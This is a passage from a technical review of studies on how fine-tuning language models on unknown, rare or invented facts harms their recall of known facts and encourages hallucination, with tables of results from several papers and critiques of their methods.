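The equation better predicts the decline within the half-and-half run. Assuming the model had fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones at early stopping, the equation predicts that learning the Unknown half would lower accuracy by 4.15 points, close to the measured drop of 4.2. The match is partly luck, because the model had already fitted a few Unknown examples by then and had not yet fitted some Known ones. For the all-Unknown set, the equation predicts a drop of at most 8.3 points, but the measured drop was 11.7.

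Models trained on a single category of Known facts are a harder test of the equation, because Gekhman and colleagues did not use them to estimate its coefficients. The equation predicts 44.2% accuracy for any fully fitted set of Known facts, but measured accuracy was 43.2% for MaybeKnown facts, 40.0% for HighlyKnown and 35.4% for WeaklyKnown. N_kn counts all three categories equally, although fitting WeaklyKnown facts is harmful. The coefficient of 7.3 therefore reflects the mix of Known facts in the training sets used to estimate it.

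### What "linear" means here

The equation is linear in the number of fitted examples, so each Unknown fact lowers predicted accuracy by the same amount, regardless of when the model learns it. Accuracy can still fall more in some epochs than in others, because the model may learn many Unknown facts in one epoch and few in another.

Accuracy at convergence falls more steeply as the share of Unknown facts in the training set approaches 100%. Between the half-Unknown and all-Unknown sets, it fell by 13.0 points, compared with the 7.8 points predicted by the equation. Dang and colleagues found a similar curve when they replaced the known facts of one type step by step. A straight line fits the PaLM 2-S data reasonably well overall, but it understates the harm when few or no Known facts remain.

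The equation also applies only to shares between 0 and 1 of a training set like this one, so it cannot predict what would happen with ten times as many Unknown facts. The high R² is less impressive than it looks because the data points are successive epochs from a small number of runs, and neighbouring epochs resemble each other.

A larger problem is that N_unk grows with training time. By the time a model has fitted most of its Unknown examples, it has also trained on its Known examples dozens of times and made many more weight updates. The equation has no term for time, so damage from long training can appear in the regression as an effect of the Unknown facts. The all-Known run helps separate the two effects, because it trains for 50 epochs with N_unk at zero, but the regression pools its records with those of all the mixtures.

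Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's second experiment, on codes from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for the functions of genes, left the same ambiguity. They trained the model on 400 terms, of which it answered 22 correctly at the start, and held back another 400, of which it answered 21 correctly. Of those 43 correct answers, 24 turned wrong at least once during 20 epochs. At any given time, the risk of turning wrong was about a tenth as high for terms included in training as for those held back. This shows that a model can lose facts it is not being trained on while it learns new ones. But there was no comparison run on known terms alone, so the experiment can't establish that the new facts caused the loss.

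### Relations absent from training

For the seven relations left out of the training data, the coefficients have the same signs but are less than half as large. Going from a fully fitted all-Known set to a fully fitted all-Unknown set lowers predicted accuracy by 3.2 + 3.0 = 6.2 points, compared with 15.6 points on the training relations. The largest measured drops are roughly the same, at about 6 and 14 points respectively.

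Accuracy falls even on such different questions, so Gekhman and colleagues argue that the model has learned a general tendency to give answers that its stored knowledge does not support. The drop is consistent with that view but does not establish it, since the weight changes that store new locations could also disturb other facts directly.

Dang and colleagues used real facts from EntityQuestions to compare accuracy on questions closer to and further from the unknown facts. They trained a model on four types of fact, with 500 examples of each, and replaced all the examples of one type with unknown ones. Compared with a model trained only on known facts, accuracy fell by an average of 37% on the altered type and 7% on a broader set of EntityQuestions questions. It fell by only 3% on the three types still trained with known facts. Training on known examples of a type seems to preserve accuracy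 on that type, which may be why accuracy fell more on the broader set than on those three types.

### Leaving the unknown facts out

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, with and without 8,000 Unknown ones, which helps separate the effect of unknown facts from that of training time. Their training curves show when accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts fell.

In the first one or two epochs of the mixed run, the model learned the question format, answered nearly all its known training questions correctly, and reached its peak accuracy of 93% on held-out questions. As it then learned the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The decline levelled off once the model stopped learning new Unknown facts. If training time alone were responsible, accuracy should have kept falling.

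Without the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable throughout. The smaller set gives half as many updates per epoch, so the two runs had different numbers of updates at the same epoch. But the known-only run shows no sign of a delayed decline, and the number of updates doesn't easily explain why the mixed run levelled off. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same two stages in two larger models.

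### Showing the model facts it cannot learn

The known-only run removes the Unknown examples, so it doesn't show whether the damage comes from training on them or from learning them. In a further experiment, Kaplan and colleagues kept all 16,000 examples but trained only some of the model's weights, which limited how many Unknown facts the model could learn.

A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of its factual knowledge. Each feed-forward layer has input matrices and an output matrix. The table gives accuracy in percent after training.

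| Weights that training could change | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward output matrices | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward input matrices | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |

The model with trainable attention layers was trained on every Unknown example as often as the fully trained model was, but it learned almost none of them, and its held-out accuracy stayed at 93.1%. Repeated training on Unknown examples is therefore not enough to cause the drop in accuracy.

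In the other rows, held-out accuracy is lower where the model learned more Unknown facts. Relative to the attention-only model, each additional percentage point of Unknown facts learned is associated with a 0.16 to 0.21 point drop in accuracy. This nearly linear relationship, in a different model and with training time held constant, supports the general form of the PaLM 2-S regression.

Accuracy does not perfectly track how many Unknown facts the model learns. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the query or the value matrix in the attention layers, the model learned under 1% of the Unknown facts but scored only 90.1% on held-out questions. It had also learned the known training questions less well, so part of that shortfall may come from the question format. A more serious problem is that freezing the feed-forward layers may protect old facts directly, by keeping the weights that store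 them from changing. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of learning new facts from the effect of changing those weights.

Under other conditions, a model can learn unknown facts and lose little accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues penalized a model for drifting from its own earlier outputs, and it still learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts while held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%. In another test, they taught a model up to a million invented places named with random strings of characters. It learned all of them and lost at most 4 points of accuracy on real places, but it lost 39 points when it was taught a million invented places with realistic names. The loss therefore depends on how the model is trained and what the new facts are about, as well as on how many it learns.

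## Training on less popular or less familiar facts

Most of the facts that a model cannot produce concern obscure people and places, which pretraining text rarely mentions. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) asked whether fine-tuning on rarely mentioned facts does harm even when the model stored those facts during pretraining.

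According to earlier accounts, the training answers should be true, the questions should resemble those users will ask, or (as Schulman argued) the facts should come from pretraining. A rarely mentioned fact can meet all three conditions, so these accounts give no reason to expect it to be worse training data than a famous one.

### A simulation in which no fact is new

Ghosal and colleagues first trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language. Each pretraining example consists of a subject token, a relation token and an answer token. In fine-tuning and testing, a question token that never occurs in pretraining replaces the relation token. The model therefore has to learn that the question token means the same as the relation token it replaces, much as a real language model has to learn to answer questions about facts from articles in its pretraining data.

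All relations are equally common, but the subjects follow a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the subject ranked k is proportional to 1/k^α. The thousandth subject appears 1/1000 as often as the first when α = 1, and about 1/32 as often when α = 0.5. Every fact in the fine-tuning and test sets also appears in pretraining, and every answer is true, so new or false facts can't explain why one fine-tuning set gives different results from another.

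Training on the most popular subjects gave about 10% higher accuracy on held-out questions than training on the least popular ones. The gap nearly disappeared when α was low and widened as α rose, because a higher α makes the rare subjects rarer relative to the common ones. The gap shrank with more pretraining steps.

The gap appeared even when the model could complete every fact correctly in the pretraining format. A sampling test in that format would have labelled all the facts Known, yet some were still much better training data than others. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a model can know some facts better than others, and they call how well it knows a fact the fact's salience. A yes-or-no label doesn't capture these differences, a limitation that Becker and colleagues acknowledge in how they sorted claims into known and unknown.

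Since extra pretraining shrank the gap, the harm probably comes from facts the model has seen only a few times. Real models have many such facts, because pretraining usually goes through most of the text about once. But the size of the effect in a language of single-token facts is a poor guide to its size in a real model.

Fine-tuning on rare facts also seems to harm a model less than fine-tuning on new ones. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on rare people whose biographies it had seen in pretraining, and did not see the fast drop in performance that followed fine-tuning on new people. This is compatible with the simulation, which compares rare facts with popular ones and contains no new facts.

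### Popular and obscure subjects with the same answers

In real data, questions about popular and obscure subjects may also differ in what they ask and in their answers. Ghosal and colleagues controlled for this with PopQA, a set of questions whose subjects range from famous to obscure. For each of three relations (country, sport and occupation), they kept only the questions with the most common answer for that relation. They then split these questions into a more popular and a less popular half, measuring popularity by traffic to the subject's Wikipedia page. The numbers in brackets are the popularity scores.

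| Answer | Example from the more popular half | Example from the less popular half |
|---|---|---|
| USA | In what country is Chrysler? (55,586) | In what country is Robinson? (142) |
| Soccer | What sport does Matty Blair play? (50,643) | What sport does Patrick Edema play? (46) |
| Actor | What is Vanessa Angel's occupation? (157,667) | What is Edwin Wallock's occupation? (68) |

A model can get all of these training questions right while ignoring the subject, by answering "actor" whenever the question is about an occupation. This shortcut always fails on the test questions because they all have other answers.

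Training on the more popular half gave 44.5% accuracy on the test questions, and training on the less popular half gave 37.4%. Both halves have the same relations and answers, so these cannot explain the 7-point difference.

The base model scored 20.1% with zero-shot prompting, in which it receives the question without any solved examples. Fine-tuning on the less popular half therefore still improved the score, probably because it taught the model the question format. It was harmful only relative to fine-tuning on better-known subjects, after which the same base model could have answered more questions.

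The three answers in this experiment are also the obvious guesses. A model that knows nothing about Edwin Wallock may still say "actor", and a sampling method such as SliCK could then classify the fact as Known. If so, a training example can do harm even when the model already answers it correctly, because the model gets the answer without knowing anything about the subject. Ghosal and colleagues similarly explain the result by arguing that such examples shift the model's attention from the subject to the type of question.

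Unlike in the simulation, the model in this experiment may not know many of the less popular facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, and reports that only about 5% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the least popular group were correct recalls. Some of the harm that Ghosal and colleagues attribute to low popularity may therefore come from training on Unknown facts.

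Gong and colleagues found a similar result using all of PopQA. They split the dataset by whether the model could give the answer under at least one prompt with solved examples. At early stopping, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.8% after training on the known facts and 31.3% after training on the unknown ones. This 5.5-point gap is close to the 6 points that Ghosal and colleagues report between the popular and unpopular halves of PopQA, though the two studies used different models.

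### Halves of three ordinary datasets

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the comparison on PopQA, part of EntityQuestions, and the history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, choosing the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point separately for each training set, so the comparison does not rely on shared settings that might favor popular facts.

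MMLU questions often have no single subject to look up on Wikipedia, so Ghosal and colleagues ranked them by the base model's loss. A low loss means the model already gives the right answer a high probability. The table shows the accuracy they report on the MMLU history questions, in percent.

| Training set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More familiar half | 61.4 | 68.7 |
| Less familiar half | 55.6 | 59.4 |
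| Whole set | 58.8 | 67.4 |

They describe the less familiar half as 7–10% worse than both other sets. This fits Mistral, where the differences are 9.3 and 8.0 points, but not Llama, where they are 5.8 and 3.2. For the other two datasets, they report that the popular half outperforms the unpopular one by 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions.

Comparing the whole set with its more familiar half shows the effect of adding the less familiar examples. Adding them lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral, even though it doubled the amount of data. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, models trained on the popular half did at least as well as those trained on the whole set. Similarly, in the deletion experiment on PaLM 2-S, removing Unknown examples did not lower accuracy at early stopping.

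Training on a randomly chosen half of the data gave only slightly worse results than training on the popular half, and clearly better results than training on the unpopular half. About half of a random sample comes from the popular half, which seems to be enough to prevent most of the damage. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues and Dang and colleagues, who saw the largest losses when the training data contained no known facts of the relevant kind. A developer with an unsorted set of questions therefore has fairly little to gain from sorting it by popularity.

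### Which test questions benefit

Ghosal and colleagues found that training on popular facts gave better accuracy than training on obscure facts, even on questions about obscure subjects. In the controlled PopQA experiment, the two training sets gave similar accuracy on the most popular 20% of test questions, and the advantage of popular training facts grew as the researchers included less popular questions. If there is no gap on the top 20%, the 7.1-point gap over the whole test set implies a gap of about 8.9 points on the remaining 80%.

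The same pattern appeared in the full datasets, and the gap widened outside the most popular 10% of test questions. In the simulation, the gap doubled when the test set grew from the most popular 5% of subjects to the most popular 10%.

The model may store popular facts more strongly than less popular ones, which would explain this. It can recall a very popular fact after either kind of training, so the choice of training data hardly matters for those facts. Whether it can still recall a less popular fact depends more on how fine-tuning has taught it to respond to questions.

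The results do not show that training on popular facts helps with the most obscure questions. Ghosal and colleagues plot accuracy on the most popular 10% of questions, then the most popular 20%, and so on, so each result includes all the earlier questions. A 10-percentage-point gap in accuracy on the most popular 70% would appear as a 7-percentage-point gap on the full set even if there were no gap on the last 30%. The model probably can't answer many of those last questions however it is fine-tuned.

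### Sorting facts by how often the model gets them right

Ye and colleagues used five groups of location facts rather than just known and unknown. One group holds the facts that the model never completed correctly in 210 samples (ten for each of the 21 templates, at temperature 0.7), and the other four divide the rest by the share of correct completions.

The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy in percent on questions from the ten location relations after training on 1,920 facts from one group. Each row is a training group, and the middle columns split the test questions into the same groups. The last column is an average across the test groups, weighted by number of questions because the groups differ greatly in size.

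| Training facts, by share of correct completions | Test: 0% | Test: up to 25% | Test: 25–50% | Test: 50–75% | Test: over 75% | Equal weights | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 16.1 | 55.0 | 71.1 | 83.5 | 45.5 | 31.4 |
| Up to 25% | 1.0 | 40.1 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 52.7 | 42.2 |
| 25–50% | 0.8 | 36.6 | 75.6 | 84.0 | 90.7 | 57.5 | 44.4 |
| 50–75% | 0.6 | 27.2 | 70.3 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 55.2 | 40.3 |
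| Over 75% | 0.6 | 24.3 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 93.2 | 53.9 | 38.7 |

With equal weights, a model trained on never-correct facts scores 12.06 points lower than one trained on the 25–50% group. The never-correct group is essentially SliCK's Unknown category, so this is mainly another comparison of unknown with known facts. Scores for the four groups of known facts differ by less than 5 points.

Weighting the groups by size leaves the 25–50% group in first place. Facts the model completes correctly at most 25% of the time move from fourth place to second, because 38% of the test questions are about them.

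The damage from poorly known facts grows with the amount of data. With 240 training examples instead of 1,920, the difference between the never-correct and 25–50% groups is only about 4.8 points, so the larger sets make it 2.5 times as big. (Ye and colleagues give the ratio as 1.50, which matches the increase in the gap divided by its original size.)

They also report one set of runs at both data sizes. Going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered the score by 10.4 points with facts the model never got right and by 5.5 points with facts from the next group up. It lowered the score by 0.5 and 1.4 points with the two groups above that, and raised it by 1.3 points with the best-known facts. More data did serious harm only when the model knew the facts poorly or not at all.

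This harm appeared before the model had learned most of the new facts. Each run lasted a single epoch, and after training on 1,920 never-correct facts, the model answered only 16.6% of its training questions correctly. In the PaLM 2-S runs with mixed data, by contrast, Unknown examples did little damage until the model had learned many of them. One possible reason for the difference is that the never-correct set contains no known facts, so the model gets no training on recalling what it already knows.

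### What popularity leaves out

Ghosal and colleagues recommend favouring well-known facts, but the results of Ye and colleagues and the MaybeKnown result for PaLM 2-S both support favouring moderately familiar ones. The studies appear to disagree partly because they measure familiarity differently.

A subject's popularity is a proxy for how often the pretraining text stated a given fact about it. That frequency predicts recall well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the OLMo model recalls it. But popularity can mislead, because a famous person's page may attract millions of readers while very few texts mention where that person went to school. *LMEnt* (2025) found that recall on PopQA tracks the number of text passages containing both subject and answer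 more closely than it tracks page views.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi observed a similar separation when they taught a model the code numbers of medical terms. Averaged over training, the model learned codes it had sometimes produced beforehand at about 2.7 times the rate of the others, after adjusting for popularity. A term's frequency in medical articles had no significant effect, but the frequency of its code did. An article can discuss ataxia at length without giving its code. These results concern how quickly a model learns a fact, not how much harm the fact does, but they show that a subject's popularity can be a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about it.

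The loss that Ghosal and colleagues used for MMLU is much closer to sampled accuracy. If the answer is a single letter, a loss of 0.69 means the model gives the right letter a probability of one half, so about half of its samples at temperature 1 would be correct. However, a model guessing at random among four options would be right a quarter of the time.

### Best-known or middling facts?

The results appear to disagree mainly because half of a dataset is a very broad selection. For 24% of the location facts that Ye and colleagues sorted for training LLaMA-3-8B, the model never gave a correct completion. For another 39%, it did so at most a quarter of the time. Only 10% of the facts were in the best-known group.

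If a developer ranked these facts by the model's accuracy and kept the top half, only about a fifth of that half would come from the best-known group, about 30% from the 25–50% group, and 26% from the group below it. Nearly half of the discarded facts would be ones the model never got right. The "well-known" half would therefore consist largely of facts the model knows only moderately well. Ranking by popularity instead would mix the groups further.

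Ghosal and colleagues never compared the best-known facts with moderately well-known ones. The narrowest selection they report is the most familiar 30% of the MMLU questions. Training on it beat training on the whole set by up to 2.5 points. Training on the more familiar half had about the same advantage, so the result gives no sign that a narrower selection helps more.

The two studies agree where they make similar comparisons. In both, training on well-known facts helps more with questions about facts the model knows less well. In the table above, training on the best-known facts beats training on facts the model never got right by 9.7 points on the best-known test questions. The advantage rises to 12.2 and 13.3 points on the next two groups, then falls to 8.2 on questions the model rarely got right before fine-tuning.

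One remaining difference from Ghosal and colleagues' results is that, on the location relations, the model scores best on each group of test questions after training on facts from the same group. The effect is strongest for facts the model completed correctly at most a quarter of the time, where it scores 40.1% after training on the matching group and 24.3% after training on the best-known facts. The pattern also holds for LLaMA-3-70B.

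Much of this advantage disappears on the 14 other relations that Ye and colleagues tested. On these relations, training LLaMA-3-8B on the 25–50% group gives the best accuracy, or comes within a point of it, on every group of test questions. Its average is 53.7%, compared with 50.3% for training on the best-known facts and 46.2% for training on the never-correct ones. The advantage on the location questions may therefore come partly from learning what kind of answer to give, such as a town or a county, and not only from better recall.

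The best facts to train on also depend on what users will ask. For questions about things the model already knows very well, training on the best-known facts works slightly better, at 93.2% compared with 90.7% for the 25–50% group. For a broader range of questions, training on moderately familiar facts works better. With equal weights, it beats training on the best-known facts by 3.6 points and training on unknown facts by 12 points, so avoiding a training set made up of unknown facts matters more than finding the ideal level of familiarity.

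Sorting the training data into groups may not be necessary. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on random mixtures of all five groups, using several amounts of data. The best result was 58.7% on the location questions, compared with 58.8% for the best single group.

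## Experiments with invented biographies

When the biographies are invented, researchers control which facts the model sees, how often and in what wording, so they do not have to estimate what it already knew. Most of these experiments use the biography format of Allen-Zhu and Li (2023).

Fine-tuning on new facts harms old ones in these experiments too, but the harm can come much sooner than it did in PaLM 2-S.

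### Confident predictions about unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 people, each with six attributes. Every sentence gives the person's name and the kind of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", so they could test recall by measuring how well the model predicted the value, without first teaching it to answer questions. For each person, they trained on 20 wordings per attribute and kept 5 others for testing, so the model could not pass the test by repeating a memorised sentence.

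The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each value is, such as how often each city appears as a birthplace. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the lowest level achievable from these frequencies alone. It began to link particular people to their attributes only after this plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Shortly after the plateau, as the model gained knowledge of the people it had trained on, its loss on the unseen people rose above the no-knowledge level because it had begun to predict wrong values confidently. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, so its confidence gives some indication of whether it knows a fact.

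Models can therefore make confident guesses without being fine-tuned on unknown facts. This doesn't refute Schulman's conjecture, since every fact in the pretraining data is unknown to the model at first.

### Losing old facts before learning new ones

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred weight updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. The model eventually learned the new facts, but much more slowly than it lost the old ones.

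The loss on the old people rose to near the no-knowledge level, but the model still got some of their attributes right. This is possible because the loss heavily penalises confident errors. Suppose a model is certain and correct about the universities of half the people, and gives the correct university a probability of 1 in 40,000 for the other half. Its average loss is about 5.3, the same as if it guessed evenly among 200 universities for everyone.

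Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data (known as replay) reduced the final damage, but a sharp initial drop remained. With 4,000 new people, even the lightest mixture drew a third of its biographies from the old population, and the heaviest drew 97%. Replay also included the people whose facts the researchers tested, so part of the improvement may come from the model relearning those facts.

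The new people, rather than fine-tuning in general, seem to have caused the collapse, because fine-tuning on people who appeared rarely in pretraining did not cause one. Accuracy on those rare people instead rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

### Are the old facts still there?

Zucchet and colleagues say the early collapse erases much of the model's knowledge, but later biography experiments suggest that the model retains most of the facts.

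Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.

To see whether the model still held the old facts, the researchers briefly retrained copies of it, saved at different points in fine-tuning, on half of the old questions. They then tested each copy on the other half, whose answers did not appear in the retraining data. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 updates, and to 96% for copies from the end of fine-tuning. The model had therefore kept almost all the facts but had stopped giving them in answer to questions.

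Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that recall can partly return without retraining on old facts. They split the possible values of each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had values from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had values from the second. They pretrained a small transformer on both groups, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

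When the new people had values from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily, reaching 94% after 1,000 updates. When the new people had values only from the second half, recall of group A fell to 53% by update 30. It then recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%, even though the training data contained nothing about group A. (These figures are for a transformer with both attention and feed-forward layers.)

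In a version with only attention layers, accuracy on group A's facts fell further, to 12%. But for 86% of those facts, the model still ranked the correct answer above all others in the same half of the answer set. It had mostly shifted towards the new people's half without confusing the old facts with one another. The slower decline that follows does more lasting damage.

### Why the harm comes early here and late in question answering

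Accuracy in the PaLM 2-S experiment peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, or about 240 to 480 updates. The Qwen model that Kaplan and colleagues trained peaked after one or two epochs of 1,000 updates each, and lost accuracy only as it learned the Unknown facts. The early collapse in the biography experiments happens well before either peak.

One difference is that those two experiments mixed known and unknown facts, while Zucchet and colleagues trained only on new people unless they added replay of old biographies. In single-epoch runs, Ye and colleagues found that training sets without known facts can also harm question answering early in training. But the lack of known facts cannot be the whole explanation, because the initial drop persisted with replay.

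Question-answering experiments may also hide some of the early loss. The base model has to learn the answer format, which raises its accuracy while unknown facts may be lowering it. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on new facts, its accuracy on 422 facts it mostly knew rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 updates, because the training documents taught it to continue a sentence with an answer. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of text as in pretraining, so their model had no new format to learn.

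What happened next in OLMo depended on the new facts:

| New facts | Updates | Old facts recalled | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 3% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 90% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 46% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 100% |

The products came from EntityQuestions, and the model did not know their manufacturers before training. Learning these facts caused a gradual loss, closer to the question-answering results, while learning about invented people caused an early collapse and a partial recovery. The type of new fact can change the timing of the loss even when the model and learning rate stay the same. Palit and colleagues suggest that the timing differs because a product gives some clue to its manufacturer, whereas an invented name gives no clue to the person's attributes. They acknowledge that the two sets also differ in other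 ways. For both sets, they chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones, which ordinary question sets do not guarantee.

The range of answers does not explain the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw. They drew the new people's values from the same full lists as the old people's, and Palit and colleagues found only a slow decline in their closest condition. The two experiments also used similar learning rates.

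A more likely reason is how thoroughly each model had learned the old facts. Zucchet and colleagues' model was pretrained on an average of 32 biographies per person, compared with 1,024 in Palit and colleagues' experiment. Facts that appear less often in training may be easier to disrupt. Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned on at least twice as many new people, and in both studies adding more new people made the collapse worse.

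Learning rate and spare capacity may also affect how much a model forgets. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed level of performance. Lower fine-tuning learning rates caused less forgetting, though the benefit levelled off. Palit and colleagues also found that a higher rate made the collapse worse.

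However, differences in learning rate alone do not explain why the decline came earlier in some studies than in others. Kaplan and colleagues used a higher rate than Zucchet and colleagues but saw a later decline, and Zheng and colleagues saw an early collapse at a sixth of the rate Zucchet and colleagues used. These comparisons are rough, since the same rate can have different effects in models of different sizes.

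Marek and colleagues also found that models forget more when pretraining has nearly filled their capacity, which they estimate at 2 to 4 bits per parameter for typical language models. At 2 bits, a model with 44 million parameters could hold about 88 million bits. The six attributes of the 64,000 people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment contain only about 4 million bits, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the collapse.

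No experiment has varied all these factors in one model. The mix of known and unknown facts seems to matter most for ordinary fine-tuning, because changing it also produces early harm in question answering.

### Making one attribute unknown

Dang and colleagues tested this mix directly. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, contains 3,000 invented people with four attributes each, split equally between known training facts, unknown training facts and test questions.

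During continued pretraining, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was trained on 50 different wordings of each known biography and 5 to 50 wordings of each test biography, so that it would learn some test facts better than others.

They fine-tuned a baseline model on questions about the known people. They then trained four more models, replacing all the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, with the last column showing accuracy on 1,000 real questions from EntityQuestions.

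| Unknown attribute in training | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Major | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the unknown attribute fell by 26 to 33 percentage points, more than half its baseline in every case. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by only about 1.5 points on average, probably because the known facts still in the training set protected it.

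The Wikidata questions had no such protection, and accuracy on them fell by 3.5 points on average. That is about 18% of the baseline score, which is a large share partly because the baseline is so low. Dang and colleagues chose only Wikidata questions that the model could answer at least some of the time, so even the baseline model was no longer giving many of these answers, or was giving them in a form that exact match rejects. The comparison measures only the further harm from unknown facts.

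The harm to the unknown attribute came almost at once. After one epoch, or about 125 updates, accuracy on it was 52% below that of a baseline trained for the same time. The gap was 54% after three epochs and 49% after twenty. Accuracy on the other attributes was 2 to 3% below the baseline after one or three epochs and about 8% below after twenty, although the results varied widely between models. The harm to the other attributes may therefore build up slowly.

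More updates did increase the harm in a separate experiment, in which Dang and colleagues taught the questions and answers through further continued pretraining. With their standard settings, unknown facts reduced accuracy on the affected attribute by about 5 percentage points on average. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 1, which gives many more updates on the same data, increased the drop to 37 points. Shorter training sequences and ten times as much data also made the drop much larger. Dang and colleagues conclude that the number of updates may alone explain these differences. However, reducing the batch size also makes each update noisier, and it lowered the baseline's accuracy too.

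### A mixed attribute or a wholly unknown one

In the four models above, every training fact about one attribute was unknown. Dang and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the attribute's known facts with unknown ones. The KeepKnown condition keeps the remaining known questions about that attribute in the training data, while RemoveKnown deletes them.

If 20% of the 1,000 questions about majors are replaced with unknown ones, KeepKnown trains on the 800 known and 200 unknown questions, and RemoveKnown trains on only the 200 unknown ones. Both also include 3,000 known questions about the other attributes, so unknown facts make up 5% of the training set in KeepKnown and about 6% in RemoveKnown.

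Despite these similar shares, RemoveKnown did much more harm, both on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. Training on an attribute whose facts are all unknown is therefore more harmful than training on one with a mix of known and unknown facts, even when the data also includes thousands of known facts about other attributes.

Without a control that leaves the attribute out of fine-tuning altogether, we can't rule out that some of RemoveKnown's extra loss came from a lack of practice at recalling majors. But that would not easily explain why RemoveKnown also did worse on Wikidata questions, so the unknown facts probably caused at least part of the loss. Dang and colleagues also tried adding a few known facts at the end of training as a remedy, because they had found that training on known facts increases the model's attention to the name in the question.

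### Spread to reasoning tasks

Dang and colleagues also built 12 reasoning tasks, three for each attribute. Some require one simple step after recalling a fact, such as naming the academic field that a person's major belongs to. Others require comparing two people, such as working out who died first. A third kind requires an unfamiliar operation, such as multiplying the digits of a birth year, which gives 252 for 1974. The training answers first state the relevant fact and then work through the steps.

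The baseline model trained on all 12 tasks and on plain questions, using only known people. Another 12 models each trained with unknown people in one reasoning task. The table shows the average change from the baseline, calculated from the accuracies Dang and colleagues report.

| Test questions | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The reasoning task with unknown people | −31.2 |
| Other reasoning tasks on the same attribute | +0.1 |
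| Reasoning tasks on other attributes | −0.3 |
| Plain questions on the same attribute | −2.8 |
| Plain questions on other attributes | −2.0 |
| Wikidata questions | −0.7 |

The drop in accuracy on the affected task varied greatly. Accuracy at giving the tenth anniversary of a person's death fell from 67.7% to 9.1%, but accuracy at saying which of two people died first fell only from 91.4% to 84.9%. A model can often answer the second question with a rough idea of the dates, and a guess is right half the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 15 points on the four tasks with two possible answers and 39 points on the other eight.

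Dang and colleagues conclude that the harm spreads to all the other groups of questions, and that it affects plain questions more than other reasoning tasks. In their results, average accuracy on the other reasoning tasks barely fell, which supports the second claim better than the first.

Even the drop in accuracy on plain questions is uncertain, because a few models account for most of it. Accuracy on plain questions about majors ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% across the 12 models, compared with 29.7% for the baseline. One of the lowest scores, 16.5%, came from a model whose unknown facts were about birth years. Some of this variation may be due to chance differences between training runs.

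### Shared wording

Dang and colleagues suggest that harm spreads to questions that share words with the task containing unknown facts. Plain questions shared 70 to 73% of their tokens with that task on average, and other reasoning tasks shared about 60%.

To separate wording from meaning, the researchers wrote new versions of each reasoning task. If the original asks whether a person's birth year is odd, one version uses similar wording but changes the meaning by asking whether it is even. Another keeps the meaning but changes the wording by asking whether the year belongs to "the category of odd values". They then compared models trained on unknown and known facts in the original task.

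| Wording | Meaning | Token overlap with original task | Drop in performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1.00 | 25.57 |
| Similar | Same | 0.97 | 18.80 |
| Similar | Different | 0.89 | 16.61 |
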